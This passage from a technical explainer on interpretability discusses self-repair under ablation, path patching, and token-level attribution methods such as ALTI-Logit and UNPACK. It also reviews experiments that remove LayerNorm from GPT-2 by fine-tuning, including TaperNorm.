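In both circuits, the component's DLA is 1 and its total effect is zero. In the first circuit it never influenced the output, whereas in the second it produced the entire output and the later layer served as a backup. A researcher can tell the two circuits apart only by looking at what the later layer wrote in the ordinary run and after the ablation.

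The model was trained without dropout, so this kind of backup doesn't require dropout either. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would make robustness useful.

### Self-repair of single heads

Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens of the Pile. They studied models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. As in the Chinchilla experiment, they used resample ablation, with replacement outputs from random other texts. They defined self-repair as

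$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DLA}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's centred logit and $\Delta\text{DLA}$ is the change in the ablated head's own score. A head's output on unrelated text usually has a DLA near zero for the token in question. If the head's original DLA was 0.5 and the ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is therefore about 0.3.

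For each head, the researchers averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head had the highest DLA. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablating a head with a high DLA usually still lowered the logit.

The averages hide a lot of variation between tokens. Ablating the same head might barely lower the correct token's logit in one case and lower it by the head's whole direct contribution in another. On some tokens the later parts of the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. For some heads in Pythia-410M, DLA had no clear correlation with the effect of ablation. One of them, L20H14, had substantial DLA scores, so a small direct contribution doesn't explain its lack of correlation.

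### How much of the repair comes from LayerNorm

In Pythia-1B, self-repair occurred even for heads in the last block, where only the final LayerNorm scale can cause it. Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLP layers to cause nearly all of the self-repair.

To test whether removing a head shrinks the normalization scale, they ablated head L11H2 in the last block of Pythia-160M, again on the 2% of tokens where its DLA was highest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation, and 100% under zero ablation.

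For heads in earlier blocks, they calculated how much the DLA of every later head and MLP layer changed, using the original scale. They subtracted these changes from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to the final LayerNorm. By this measure, LayerNorm compensated for around 30% of a head's DLA on average in many layers of the models they tested.

This figure is LayerNorm's part of the self-repair divided by the head's DLA, although the paper's introduction describes it as possibly 30% of the self-repair. If a head has a DLA of 1.0 and the model makes up for 0.6 of it, with LayerNorm contributing 0.3, then LayerNorm's share is 30% of the DLA but half of the self-repair.

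The average also depends on a correction for extreme values. When a head's DLA on a token is close to zero, dividing by it can give a very large percentage, so Rushing and Nanda set negative percentages to 0 and those above 100 to 100 before averaging. Suppose LayerNorm restored 50% of the DLA on half of the tokens and made the loss 50% worse on the other half. The true average would be zero, but the corrected average would be 25%. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as an indication that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate. It agrees with the frozen-scale experiments in GPT-2 small, where the effect was also too large to ignore.

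### Neurons that stop erasing

Within the MLP layers, much of the repair came from a few neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated head L10H11 in Pythia-160M and looked at the last MLP layer on tokens where that layer repaired the most. On each token, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative DLA in the ordinary run and a less negative one after the ablation. The neuron had been erasing, and it erased less once the head's output was gone, which the researchers call anti-erasure.

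The last MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When head L30H8 was ablated, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's DLA in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate differ between texts, though. For L10H11, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

Rushing and Nanda considered calculating a figure for neurons comparable to the 30% for LayerNorm, but decided that it would depend too much on details of the experiment. One difficulty is that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed their contributions slightly, and these changes largely cancelled out. The neurons that contributed most to the repair could therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair, with other neurons offsetting the excess.

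It remains unclear why models self-repair. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer refines a draft of the prediction held in the residual stream. On this view, if one head doesn't make its usual contribution, the stream still lacks it, and a later head that can make the same contribution does so. As evidence, they added the output of head L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium back into the stream that the head reads, and the head then contributed less. But they also report that induction heads and the heads that support them don't seem to benefit from self-repair, which suggests that the idea explains only some of what models do.

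### What can go wrong with an ablation

An ablation changes the model's internal state, often to one that no text could produce. Later layers were not trained on such states, so their response may reveal little about what they ordinarily do. This is a reason not to treat the total effect measured by ablation as the truth and DLA as an approximation to it.

Zero ablation is the most extreme case. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing the output of one head in the last block of Pythia-160M with zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had a positive DLA. No later layer was involved. The ablation shortened the residual stream so much that the logit gained more from LayerNorm enlarging the other contributions than it lost from removing the head's own.

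McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation the most principled choice because it replaces a component's output with one the component actually produces on other text. The method is noisy, so they recommend averaging the effects over many replacements. Each replacement also brings in information from the other text, and its combination with the rest of the original run may still be unnatural.

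Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalization scale fixed during an ablation. Fixing the scale removes the part of self-repair that comes from LayerNorm. But in the unmodified model the scale would change if the component wrote something else, so the result no longer describes how that model would respond. Whether to fix the scale depends on whether one wants to study what the later layers do or how the output changes.

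Compensation is a problem even when an ablation is perfectly natural. In the takeover circuit above, ablating the component has zero total effect, although that component alone produced the result in the ordinary run. A search that ranks components by total effect would discard it. Rushing and Nanda are not too worried about this for circuit discovery, since a few components tend to matter far more than the rest and repair is usually incomplete. Components near the cut-off are most at risk, because a strongly repaired one may fall below it while a weakly repaired one with a lower DLA stays above it.

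DLA and ablation therefore measure different effects, and a disagreement between them is a reason to examine the layers between the component and the logits. Several methods try to do this systematically.

### Path patching

Path patching changes only what a component sends along a chosen route, whereas activation patching changes everything the component influences. In the version by Wang and colleagues, the route runs from one head, the sender, to one or more receivers. A receiver can be the final residual stream, as in their search for the name movers, or, for example, the queries of a later head. They patch the sender's output while holding the other heads fixed, and record the resulting values at the receivers. They then insert those values into a fresh run on the original prompt and let the later layers recompute. The change in the logit difference measures how much the sender affects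 the prediction through those receivers, excluding effects that reach them through other heads.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that both add their output to a residual stream. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$. The input appears four times, once for each route through the network, so we can give each appearance its own label:

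$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

To test whether $f_1$ needs the output of $f_0$, we feed another text into $x_3$ and leave the other three inputs unchanged. If the output stays the same, the route from $f_0$ to $f_1$ doesn't matter for the behaviour. This procedure doesn't assume linearity. LayerNorm computes a new scale each time, though possibly from a mixture of the two texts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard account of induction heads on a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In this account, induction heads rely on an earlier head that marks each position with the preceding token. They kept only the routes the account requires and fed random other text into the remaining routes through the induction heads. They then compared the model's loss on each token with the original loss. On their scale, 0% means the account is no better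 than assuming the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it reproduces the loss on every token.

The standard account scored 28.2%. Adding routes through first-layer heads that carry information about the current token raised this to 48.6%, and allowing the heads to match up to three tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One of the induction heads also turned out to make any earlier token more likely to recur, regardless of what came before it. Including the routes for this effect raised the score to 73.5%. The standard account was correct but left out most of what the two heads did on ordinary text.

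The choice of the other text determines what the method can find. For prompts such as "The organization estimates that 42-", GPT-2 small usually continues with a number. Adding noise to the inputs of heads 5.6 and 6.1 lowered the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5% and 83.9%, respectively. Patching in the same heads' outputs from a prompt with a different number made almost no difference. The two heads seem to respond to the presence of a number but not to its value, so patching from a prompt that also contains a number reveals little of their effect.

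A high score also shows only that a set of routes is sufficient. If five heads always promote the same answer, any three of them can reproduce the result, and path patching gives no reason to include the other two. Redundant heads like these also make ablation results hard to interpret, so path patching doesn't remove that difficulty. Path patching is also laborious, because someone has to propose the routes and run the model for each proposal. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate many such effects at once, but it introduces another approximation.

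### Tracing logits back to the input tokens

Other methods trace indirect influence without changing the run. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which attributes a logit to the prompt's tokens instead of the model's components. Like DLA, it starts by splitting what each attention layer adds to the logit among the positions the layer read from. But by the middle of a model, the vector at a position no longer represents only the token there, because earlier attention layers have mixed in information from other positions.

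ALTI-Logit therefore estimates what share of each vector came from each input token and divides the credit accordingly. Suppose an attention layer takes 10 logits from one position and 4 from another. If the word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. The word's total is the sum of these amounts over all layers.

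The calculation treats the attention weights and the normalization scales as constants, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains in extending ALTI-Logit to the Llama models. It also assumes that a token's credit is proportional to its share of a vector, so a token that makes up half of a vector receives half of the credit, even if the part that raised the logit came entirely from another token. ALTI-Logit does not divide the MLP layers' direct contributions to the logit among the input tokens.

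Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on grammatical tasks where one word determines the right answer, such as the subject that decides whether a verb should be "has" or "have", and on choosing between two names. They ranked the words in each prompt by score and checked how high the decisive word ranked. In GPT-2 and several other models, ALTI-Logit ranked it higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting words did. Its advantage over a version without the mixing step was clearest when the decisive word was far from the verb.

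This shows that the scores agree with the rules of grammar, but not necessarily that they identify what the model relied on. A model could get the verb right using some other clue, and a faithful method would then identify that clue and do badly on the test. The researchers made no causal interventions, and they recommend the method as a debugging tool alongside others.

### Tracing credit through queries, keys and values

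*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that traces a prediction back through the model's components to the input tokens. It starts with the DLA of every component at the last position. It then passes each component's score back to the earlier components that influenced it, and repeats this until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

For an attention head, UNPACK first divides the score among the positions that the head read from. In its fullest version, it then divides each part equally among the query, key and value routes, and splits each route's share among earlier components in proportion to their contributions. ALTI-Logit lacks the query and key routes because it takes the attention weights as given. These routes let UNPACK credit a head that only influences where a later head attends. For an MLP layer, UNPACK divides the score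 among neurons and then among the components that activated them.

UNPACK divides by the recorded scale at every LayerNorm, so it repeats DLA's approximation at each step back through the model. When it splits the query or the key, it also holds the other fixed. Giving the three routes equal weight is a choice and doesn't follow from the model's computation.

Chen and colleagues tested 100 prompts of the name task. In GPT-2 small, the correct name received the most credit of any token on 97% of the prompts, compared with 21% for a version that followed only the keys. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the correct name received the most credit on every prompt. The model's answer is a copy of that name, so a method could do well on this test just by crediting the copied word.

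Comparing the two mentions of the wrong name is more informative. When UNPACK traced the support for " John" over " Mary" in GPT-2 small, the first "John" had an average score of 22.2 and the second only 7.3. In control prompts with three different names, the name that replaced the second "John" had a score of 23.9 for itself. This fits the known circuit, in which the second mention triggers the heads that suppress the name. UNPACK also recovered the main connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, with the expected type of head among the top 100 components in at least 95% of traces. However, these connections were visible only when the researchers looked separately at the query, key or value route that the earlier study had identified.

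The main causal check tested the scores UNPACK uses for individual connections. In five Pythia models, the researchers removed a component's output from the input of either all later attention layers or all later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the drop in prediction quality averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers. These results support the estimates of how strongly components communicate, but the experiment didn't test the credit UNPACK assigns by passing scores back through many layers.

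That second step can assign very large credit when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by their small total. UNPACK therefore sets a minimum for the divisor. In a test on ten prompts, UNPACK without the minimum ranked the correct name above the second mention of the wrong name only half of the time, and the pattern for the two mentions reversed. With a moderate minimum, it ranked the correct name higher every time.

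A method like this could, in principle, account for the erasure of a head's output, as happens to L0H2 in GELU-4L. The heads that erase L0H2's output have negative scores, and UNPACK would pass part of each score back to L0H2 along the value route, offsetting its positive score. Since only a third of the credit takes that route, the offset would probably be too small. Chen and colleagues tested the attributions only on the name task, so how well they account for erasure is unknown.

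## Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 by fine-tuning

Several researchers have tried to eliminate DLA's frozen-scale error by changing the model. They replace each LayerNorm's computed scale with a constant and keep training until the model adapts. This works for all four sizes of GPT-2 with a small increase in loss, but the training can fail, and the largest resulting model makes very large errors on a few unusual texts.

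### Replacing a computed scale with a constant

The replacement keeps everything in LayerNorm except the standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}_{\text{fixed}}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is a single number that doesn't depend on the text. The operation is now affine, so one can fold all of it, including the division, into the next layer's weights. The gain $\gamma$ remains trainable, so later training can correct for a poorly chosen $\bar\sigma$.

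Switching to a constant disturbs the model because real scales vary. If a position's true scale is 20% above the constant, the next layer receives an input 20% longer than before. This changes its output and therefore the input to every later layer, so those layers' constants no longer match their inputs either. The mismatch is far worse at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, because their vectors are unusually long.

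Heimersheim found that GPT-2 small can't recover if all its scales become constant at once. The loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of only 10.8, so the broken model was putting most of its probability on wrong tokens. When he gradually replaced the scales with constants, the loss still jumped, sometimes to about 20, but further training brought it back to roughly its original value.

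### The first removal, in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim's procedure splits the LayerNorm before each attention layer into two copies. One feeds the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, and the other feeds the values, which determine what it copies. This turns GPT-2 small's 25 LayerNorms into 37, which are removed separately. The values were more sensitive to a constant scale, so he removed their LayerNorms after those for the queries and keys. A likely reason is that softmax keeps attention weights between 0 and 1 however large the queries and keys are, whereas an error in the values directly changes the head's output.

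He gave the first position and end-of-text tokens a second, larger constant. (For end-of-text tokens, only the value inputs needed this.) He estimated both constants from 16 OpenWebText prompts, and near the end of training he removed the exceptions too, so that every position used the same number. After 200 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, his best run followed this schedule:

| Training step | Change to the model |
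|---|---|
| 200 to 420 | Constant scale before the MLP layers, one block every 20 steps |
| 440 to 660 | Constant scale for queries and keys, one block every 20 steps |
| 680 to 1,010 | Constant scale for values, one block every 30 steps |
| 1,040 | Constant scale in the final LayerNorm |
| 1,060 | No more exception for end-of-text tokens |
| 1,160 | No more exception for the first position |

The order and speed of removal both matter. In an early trial that removed the final LayerNorm first, the loss rose very high and was still 3.138 after 400 steps, although that trial also skipped the initial fine-tuning. In a run that removed many LayerNorms at once, the OpenWebText loss never fell below 3.1. A run that spread the removals as widely as possible had no large spikes, but its final loss of 3.006 was slightly worse than the best run's.

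Most runs took about 1,000 steps, which corresponds to roughly 500 million tokens and two hours on one A100 GPU. The best one took 1,200. Heimersheim compared it with the original model and with a vanilla fine-tuned model that had the same number of steps and the same learning-rate schedule:

| GPT-2 small | OpenWebText loss | Pile loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
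| Vanilla fine-tuned | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| LayerNorm-free | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

The LayerNorm-free model beats the original on OpenWebText only because it was fine-tuned on that dataset. The vanilla model was also fine-tuned on it, so it is the fairer comparison. The loss difference of 0.034 between these two models means that the LayerNorm-free model gives the correct token about 3% less probability, as a geometric mean. On the Pile, a more varied dataset that neither model saw during fine-tuning, the difference is 0.050.

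HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage from four options. GPT-2 small does little better than the 25% it would get by guessing, so the test couldn't reveal much damage. (The paper's text gives the 30.0% to the original model, but its results table gives it to the vanilla one.)

A loss difference of 0.05 is small for interpretability research but would matter to a company training a commercial model. Heimersheim used published scaling laws to estimate that it is equivalent to shrinking GPT-2 small from 117 million parameters to 93 million. He wanted a language model about as capable as GPT-2 that would be easier to analyze, and didn't expect anyone to remove LayerNorm from a production model.

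He also reported that in the two runs with a decreasing learning rate, including the best one, the loss began to rise again towards the end, long after the last LayerNorm had been removed. He couldn't explain why.

### Larger GPT-2 models

Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended the procedure to GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. An early version that worked for GPT-2 small failed on the larger models, and they made two main changes.

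One was to measure the scale during training, because the typical length of the residual stream drifts and a constant calculated in advance may no longer fit by the time it is used. Baroni and colleagues recalculated each LayerNorm's average scale on every batch and fixed it when they removed that LayerNorm. For Large and XL, they smoothed these values with an exponential moving average, which blends each new measurement with earlier ones, so that one unrepresentative batch couldn't set the constant.

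They also added a second term to the training loss, which penalizes differences in scale between positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the scale at one position just before the final LayerNorm, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average over the batch, excluding first positions and end-of-text tokens. The penalty still applies to those positions, so it pushes their unusually long vectors towards the length of the rest. The penalty fell quickly at the start of training, which suggests that the models could easily learn to keep their scales similar. Once they did, a single constant became a better substitute for each computed scale, and the spikes in the main loss shrank.

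Removing LayerNorm took 300 steps and 1.5 GPU-hours for GPT-2 Small, 500 steps and 3.5 hours for Medium, 600 steps and 8 hours for Large, and 800 steps and 26 hours for XL. At about half a million tokens per step, that is 157 million tokens for the smallest model and 413 million for the largest, which has twelve times as many parameters. Baroni and colleagues take the slow growth in data as a sign that removal could scale further. However, although these four schedules worked, nobody searched for the shortest one at each size.

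The vanilla models in the table below trained for the same number of steps without the extra penalty. The filtered Pile leaves out texts containing tokens that don't appear in OpenWebText.

| Model | Version | OpenWebText | Pile | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Original | 3.1006 | 2.8450 | 2.7899 |
| Small | Vanilla fine-tuned | 3.0126 | 2.8511 | 2.8112 |
| Small | LayerNorm-free | 3.0797 | 2.8852 | 2.8757 |
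| Medium | Original | 2.8145 | 2.5163 | 2.5390 |
| Medium | Vanilla fine-tuned | 2.7390 | 2.5752 | 2.5724 |
| Medium | LayerNorm-free | 2.7642 | 2.6579 | 2.6352 |
| Large | Original | 2.6623 | 2.5320 | 2.4347 |
| Large | Vanilla fine-tuned | 2.6240 | 2.6233 | 2.5074 |
| Large | LayerNorm-free | 2.6384 | 2.7504 | 2.5159 |
| XL | Original | 2.5567 | 2.4436 | 2.3739 |
| XL | Vanilla fine-tuned | 2.4799 | 2.4673 | 2.3821 |
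| XL | LayerNorm-free | 2.5052 | 130.2197 | 2.3992 |

Baroni and colleagues measure how much removing LayerNorm raises the loss relative to whichever baseline had the lower loss. That baseline is always the vanilla fine-tuned model on OpenWebText and always the original model on both versions of the Pile. The choice of baseline makes a big difference for GPT-2 Large. On the filtered Pile, the loss without LayerNorm is 0.081 above the original's, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 0.073 of this, and removing LayerNorm adds less than 0.01. For GPT-2 Small, removing LayerNorm accounts for 0.065 of the 0.086 gap.

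On OpenWebText, the LayerNorm-free model's loss is higher than the vanilla model's by 0.067 for Small, 0.025 for Medium, 0.014 for Large and 0.025 for XL, so the gap doesn't grow steadily with size. On the unfiltered Pile it does grow over the first three sizes, from 0.034 to 0.083 to 0.127, even before the breakdown in XL. This is some evidence that the larger LayerNorm-free models perform worse on text unlike their training data.

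When Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned for longer, the gap from the vanilla models stayed about the same. They suggest that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit that further training can't replace. But their gap for GPT-2 small is twice the 0.034 that Heimersheim found with the earlier procedure. The evaluations aren't identical, but the difference suggests that part of the gap depends on the removal procedure.

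### Three texts with enormous losses

The LayerNorm-free XL model has an average loss of 130 because of three sequences out of 10,000, in which the loss at a few tokens reaches as much as 5 million. Its median loss on the Pile is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, and 99.9% of the losses fall in a similar range for both models.

Baroni and colleagues traced the failures to rare whitespace and control characters. One of the sequences is a court document in which a line break precedes a form feed, the character that marks a new page. The model's loss on the form feed is 54, and many ordinary words later in the text have losses in the thousands. The fine-tuning data contained no such combination of characters.

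A model with a final LayerNorm could hardly make errors this large. In GPT-2 XL, LayerNorm gives every final vector a length of 40 before the gain, so no logit can exceed a limit set by the weights. If a constant scale replaces LayerNorm, a residual stream that becomes a thousand times longer than usual produces logits a thousand times larger. The penalty on uneven scales doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the training text.

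The problem doesn't show up on the filtered Pile because the filter removes the kind of text that causes it. XL's loss of 2.40 on that dataset is a fair measure of the model on text resembling OpenWebText. Researchers should check the lengths of the model's final vectors before using it on source code or scanned documents.

### Failed runs and the limits of the result

Many training runs failed. When only some LayerNorms had been removed, the loss could spike on particular inputs and never recover. The gradients exploded most often while the researchers were removing the scales for the values, sometimes over several steps and sometimes in a single one. They suspect that the constant no longer matched the actual scale. For Large and XL, they had to tune the learning rate and other settings extensively, which used a lot of computing time.

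Some parts of the schedule were more cautious than necessary. In a few experiments, the team could remove the scales for all the MLP layers at once, or for all the queries and keys at once. Only the values always needed gaps between removals.

They also adapted the code to the Pythia models but ran out of time before finishing. The April 2026 slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list as an open question whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". The wording doesn't make clear whether the Pythia work had succeeded by then.

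In 2025 the team concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". For the conference version, they added "Small" to the title and claimed only that these models can perform comparably without LayerNorm at inference. This narrower claim fits the evidence better. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 doesn't work at all with constant scales, so its original weights depend on the computed scales. The experiments show that a short period of training can produce weights that work with constant scales.

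### Tapering many LayerNorms together

Kanavalau and colleagues avoided the long sequence of removals. Their method, TaperNorm, mixes the computed scale with a constant one and moves gradually from the first to the second. For RMSNorm it is

$$\text{TaperNorm}(x)=g\,\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma$$

All the tapered layers share a single number, the gate $g$. At $g=1$ they are ordinary normalization layers, and at $g=0$ they multiply by fixed numbers. The LayerNorm version works the same way.

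This lets all the scales change together without the sudden disruption that ruined GPT-2 when Heimersheim froze them all at once. If a position's scale is 20% above the typical value, replacing it outright makes the next layer's input 20% too long. At $g=0.9$ the input is only 2% too long, and the model can adapt before the gate closes further. Heimersheim had briefly tried such a gradual change and recommended it for future work.

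Kanavalau and colleagues choose the constant $c$ that minimizes the squared difference between the two branches when tapering begins. If all gains are equal, $c$ is the average scale divided by the average squared scale. Suppose half of the positions have a scale of 1 and half have a scale of 3. Dividing by the average scale would multiply every vector by 0.5, but this method multiplies them by 2/5, or 0.4. The smaller factor reduces the error on long vectors, which contribute most to the squared error. After tapering begins, $c$ stays fixed while the gains continue to train.

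Kanavalau and colleagues tested two versions. Internal-Taper removes normalization inside the blocks but keeps the final normalization, while All-Taper removes both. DLA's error comes entirely from the final scale, so Internal-Taper leaves DLA as inexact as before, although it simplifies the routes between earlier components. Only All-Taper makes DLA equal to the direct effect, but the researchers found it more fragile than Internal-Taper.

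### Why the final scale is harder to remove

Without a final normalization to cancel changes in length, doubling the last residual stream vector doubles every logit, ignoring biases. This scaling can lower the loss even if the model learns nothing new about language.

Suppose there are only two tokens, and the correct one has a logit of 2 while the other has 0. The model gives the correct token a probability of 88%, for a loss of 0.127. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.018. More generally, if all the logits $z_i$ grow in proportion, the loss changes at a rate of

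$$\sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $y$ is the correct token. The sum is the average logit, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If the correct token has the highest logit, this average must be below $z_y$, so the rate is negative and inflating the logits lowers the loss. Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth "logit chasing".

The proof covers only positions where the model already ranks the correct token first. Where the model is wrong, inflation usually raises the loss. If the correct token in the example were the one with a logit of 0, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. For a model that is right exactly as often as its probabilities imply, the pressures to inflate and to shrink cancel on average. Inflation lowers the average loss if the model is underconfident, or if it can lengthen the vector mainly on texts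 where it is right. The proof therefore explains how inflation can start, but doesn't show that it must continue.

In the experiments it did occur. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalization from small models without any other control on scale, the logits grew rapidly. They then added a penalty with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scale}}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s-s_{\text{target}})^2\big]$$

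Here $s$ is the scale of the final stream at one position, and the target is the average of $s$ before tapering. The gradient of the penalty moves $s$ back toward the target whether the vector is too long or too short. The penalty strongly suppressed the growth in logits.

Baroni and colleagues' penalty is similar but compares each scale with the average of the current batch, so it keeps scales equal without fixing their size. The penalty is zero whether every position has a scale of 10 or every position has a scale of 20. Even with the fixed target, the model can still inflate the logits by increasing the gains or the unembedding weights. Ordinary models can do this too, but those weights are the same for every text, so the model can't use them to become more confident on one text than on another.

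### Results with TaperNorm

Kanavalau and colleagues first tested on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple children's stories. They trained eight-layer models with RMSNorm from scratch, using six random seeds for each size, and applied the fixed-target penalty to both tapered versions.

| Parameters | Baseline loss | Internal-Taper | All-Taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.1538 | 2.1852 (+1.46%) | 2.1930 (+1.82%) |
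| 3 million | 1.7561 | 1.7828 (+1.52%) | 1.7874 (+1.78%) |
| 9 million | 1.4620 | 1.4837 (+1.48%) | 1.4837 (+1.48%) |
| 30 million | 1.2768 | 1.2859 (+0.71%) | 1.2868 (+0.78%) |

Removing the final normalization as well hurts performance only slightly more than removing the others alone. But the All-Taper figure for 9 million parameters leaves out one of the six runs because its loss was unusually high, so a researcher who trains only one such model may get a bad one.

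For GPT-2, Kanavalau and colleagues reused Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuning settings and compared the results with the models Baroni's team had published. The next table gives each model's loss minus the loss of the vanilla model of the same size. "Sequential" refers to Baroni and colleagues' LayerNorm-free models.

| Text | Model | Sequential | Internal-Taper | All-Taper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
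| OpenWebText | Small | +0.0671 | +0.0458 | +0.0559 |
| OpenWebText | Medium | +0.0252 | +0.0160 | +0.0325 |
| OpenWebText | Large | +0.0144 | +0.0037 | −0.0010 |
| OpenWebText | XL | +0.0253 | +0.0345 | +0.0506 |
| Filtered Pile | Small | +0.0645 | +0.0262 | +0.0304 |
| Filtered Pile | Medium | +0.0628 | +0.0212 | +0.0467 |
| Filtered Pile | Large | +0.0085 | −0.0164 | −0.0260 |
| Filtered Pile | XL | +0.0171 | +0.0023 | +0.0179 |

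Neither of the two methods that remove every LayerNorm is consistently better. All-Taper does better for Small and Large, sequential removal does better for XL, and the result for Medium depends on the text. Each figure comes from one model, so differences of about 0.01 may be due to chance.

The Large model without any LayerNorm matches or beats its vanilla counterpart, which suggests that removal doesn't always leave a lasting gap. But the vanilla Large model is a weak baseline on the filtered Pile, where fine-tuning had made it worse than the original model. The All-Taper version's loss there is still 0.047 above the original's.

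On the unfiltered Pile, the All-Taper version of XL had an average loss of 2.65, which is 0.21 above the original model's but far below 130. Anchoring the scale to a fixed target may have helped. The result may also have been luck, since three sequences caused the whole problem in the sequential model, and a slightly different run might have handled them better. Kanavalau and colleagues describe robustness to unusual activations and unfamiliar text as an open question.

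The final LayerNorm caused less trouble in the sequential procedure than these experiments might suggest. Baroni and colleagues removed it last, and most of their failures came earlier, when they removed LayerNorm from the attention values. Their runs were also much shorter, which gave the logits far less time to grow. They trained GPT-2 XL for only 78 steps after removing its final LayerNorm, whereas the TinyStories models trained for 500,000 to a million steps in total.

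### Removal from a modified GPT-2

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed LayerNorm for a different reason, to help an automated solver prove statements about a model's circuits. LayerNorm's square root and division make the formulas hard for a solver to handle. He started with a model the size of GPT-2 small that differed from it in using sparsemax instead of softmax for attention and LeakyReLU as the activation function in the MLP layers. Both functions are piecewise linear, and sparsemax can set attention weights to exactly zero.

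Removing all 25 LayerNorms raised this model's OpenWebText loss from 3.1969 to 3.2056, an increase of only 0.0087. The fine-tuning took 5,000 steps and about 1.3 billion tokens, more than twice as many as Heimersheim's best run. The baseline is the model before those steps, so the benefit of extra training may hide part of the increase in loss caused by removing LayerNorm. A control model fine-tuned in the same way, but with its LayerNorms kept, would show how much.

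Somani also tried training models from scratch with a piecewise linear replacement for LayerNorm, which raised the loss by almost 0.2 compared with his standard GPT-2. In his experiments, training with LayerNorm and removing it afterwards raised the loss much less.

### Models that never had LayerNorm

One could also train a model without LayerNorm from the start. Noa Nabeshima's TinyModel (2024), a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, has no normalization, so its DLA is exact. Baroni and colleagues expect this approach to work only for small models, because normalization keeps the training of large ones stable. Other researchers have trained deeper networks without normalization by choosing the initial weights carefully or by making each layer's contribution start near zero. Those methods aim at stable training, but DLA would also be exact in a model with no final normalization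 or other nonlinearity between the last residual stream and the logits.

Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces each normalization layer with the function $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to every coordinate separately, where $\alpha$ is a learned number. Models with Dynamic Tanh perform about as well as those with LayerNorm in several settings and don't have to calculate a mean or standard deviation. But $\tanh$ is nonlinear, so it creates the same kind of problem for DLA as LayerNorm does.

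Suppose two components each write 1 to the same coordinate, and $\alpha$ is 1. The output is $\tanh(2)$, or about 0.96. If we froze the ratio of output to input, as DLA freezes the normalization scale, each component would get 0.48. But removing either component lowers the output by only 0.20, to $\tanh(1)$, or about 0.76. LayerNorm has one scale to freeze per position, whereas Dynamic Tanh would have 768 ratios in a model of GPT-2 small's width.

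## What the LayerNorm-free models show about attribution

Removing LayerNorm makes DLA equal to the direct effect, but it leaves attention, the MLP nonlinearities and all indirect effects in place. Removal made no measurable difference to attribution patching, a gradient-based method that researchers had expected to benefit. It also disabled a mechanism that moderates the original GPT-2's confidence, so findings from a LayerNorm-free model may not apply to the original.

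### What becomes exact

If the final scale is a constant $\bar s$, the logit of a token $t$ is

$$\text{logit}_t=\sum_i c_i\cdot\frac{w_t}{\bar s}+k_t$$

The vector $w_t/\bar s$ is the same at every position of every text. A component's direct effect on the token's logit is therefore the dot product of its output with this vector, and the direct effect of removing several components together is the sum of their separate direct effects. In the earlier example with two components, the direct effects on the logit of X were 0.4 each, although the logit was 1.4. If the model always divided by 5, the direct effects would be 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4.

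In a LayerNorm-free model, a head's average contribution to a token's logit over many texts equals the contribution of its average output. The two can differ in an ordinary model, because the same output vector contributes more on texts where the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller scale.

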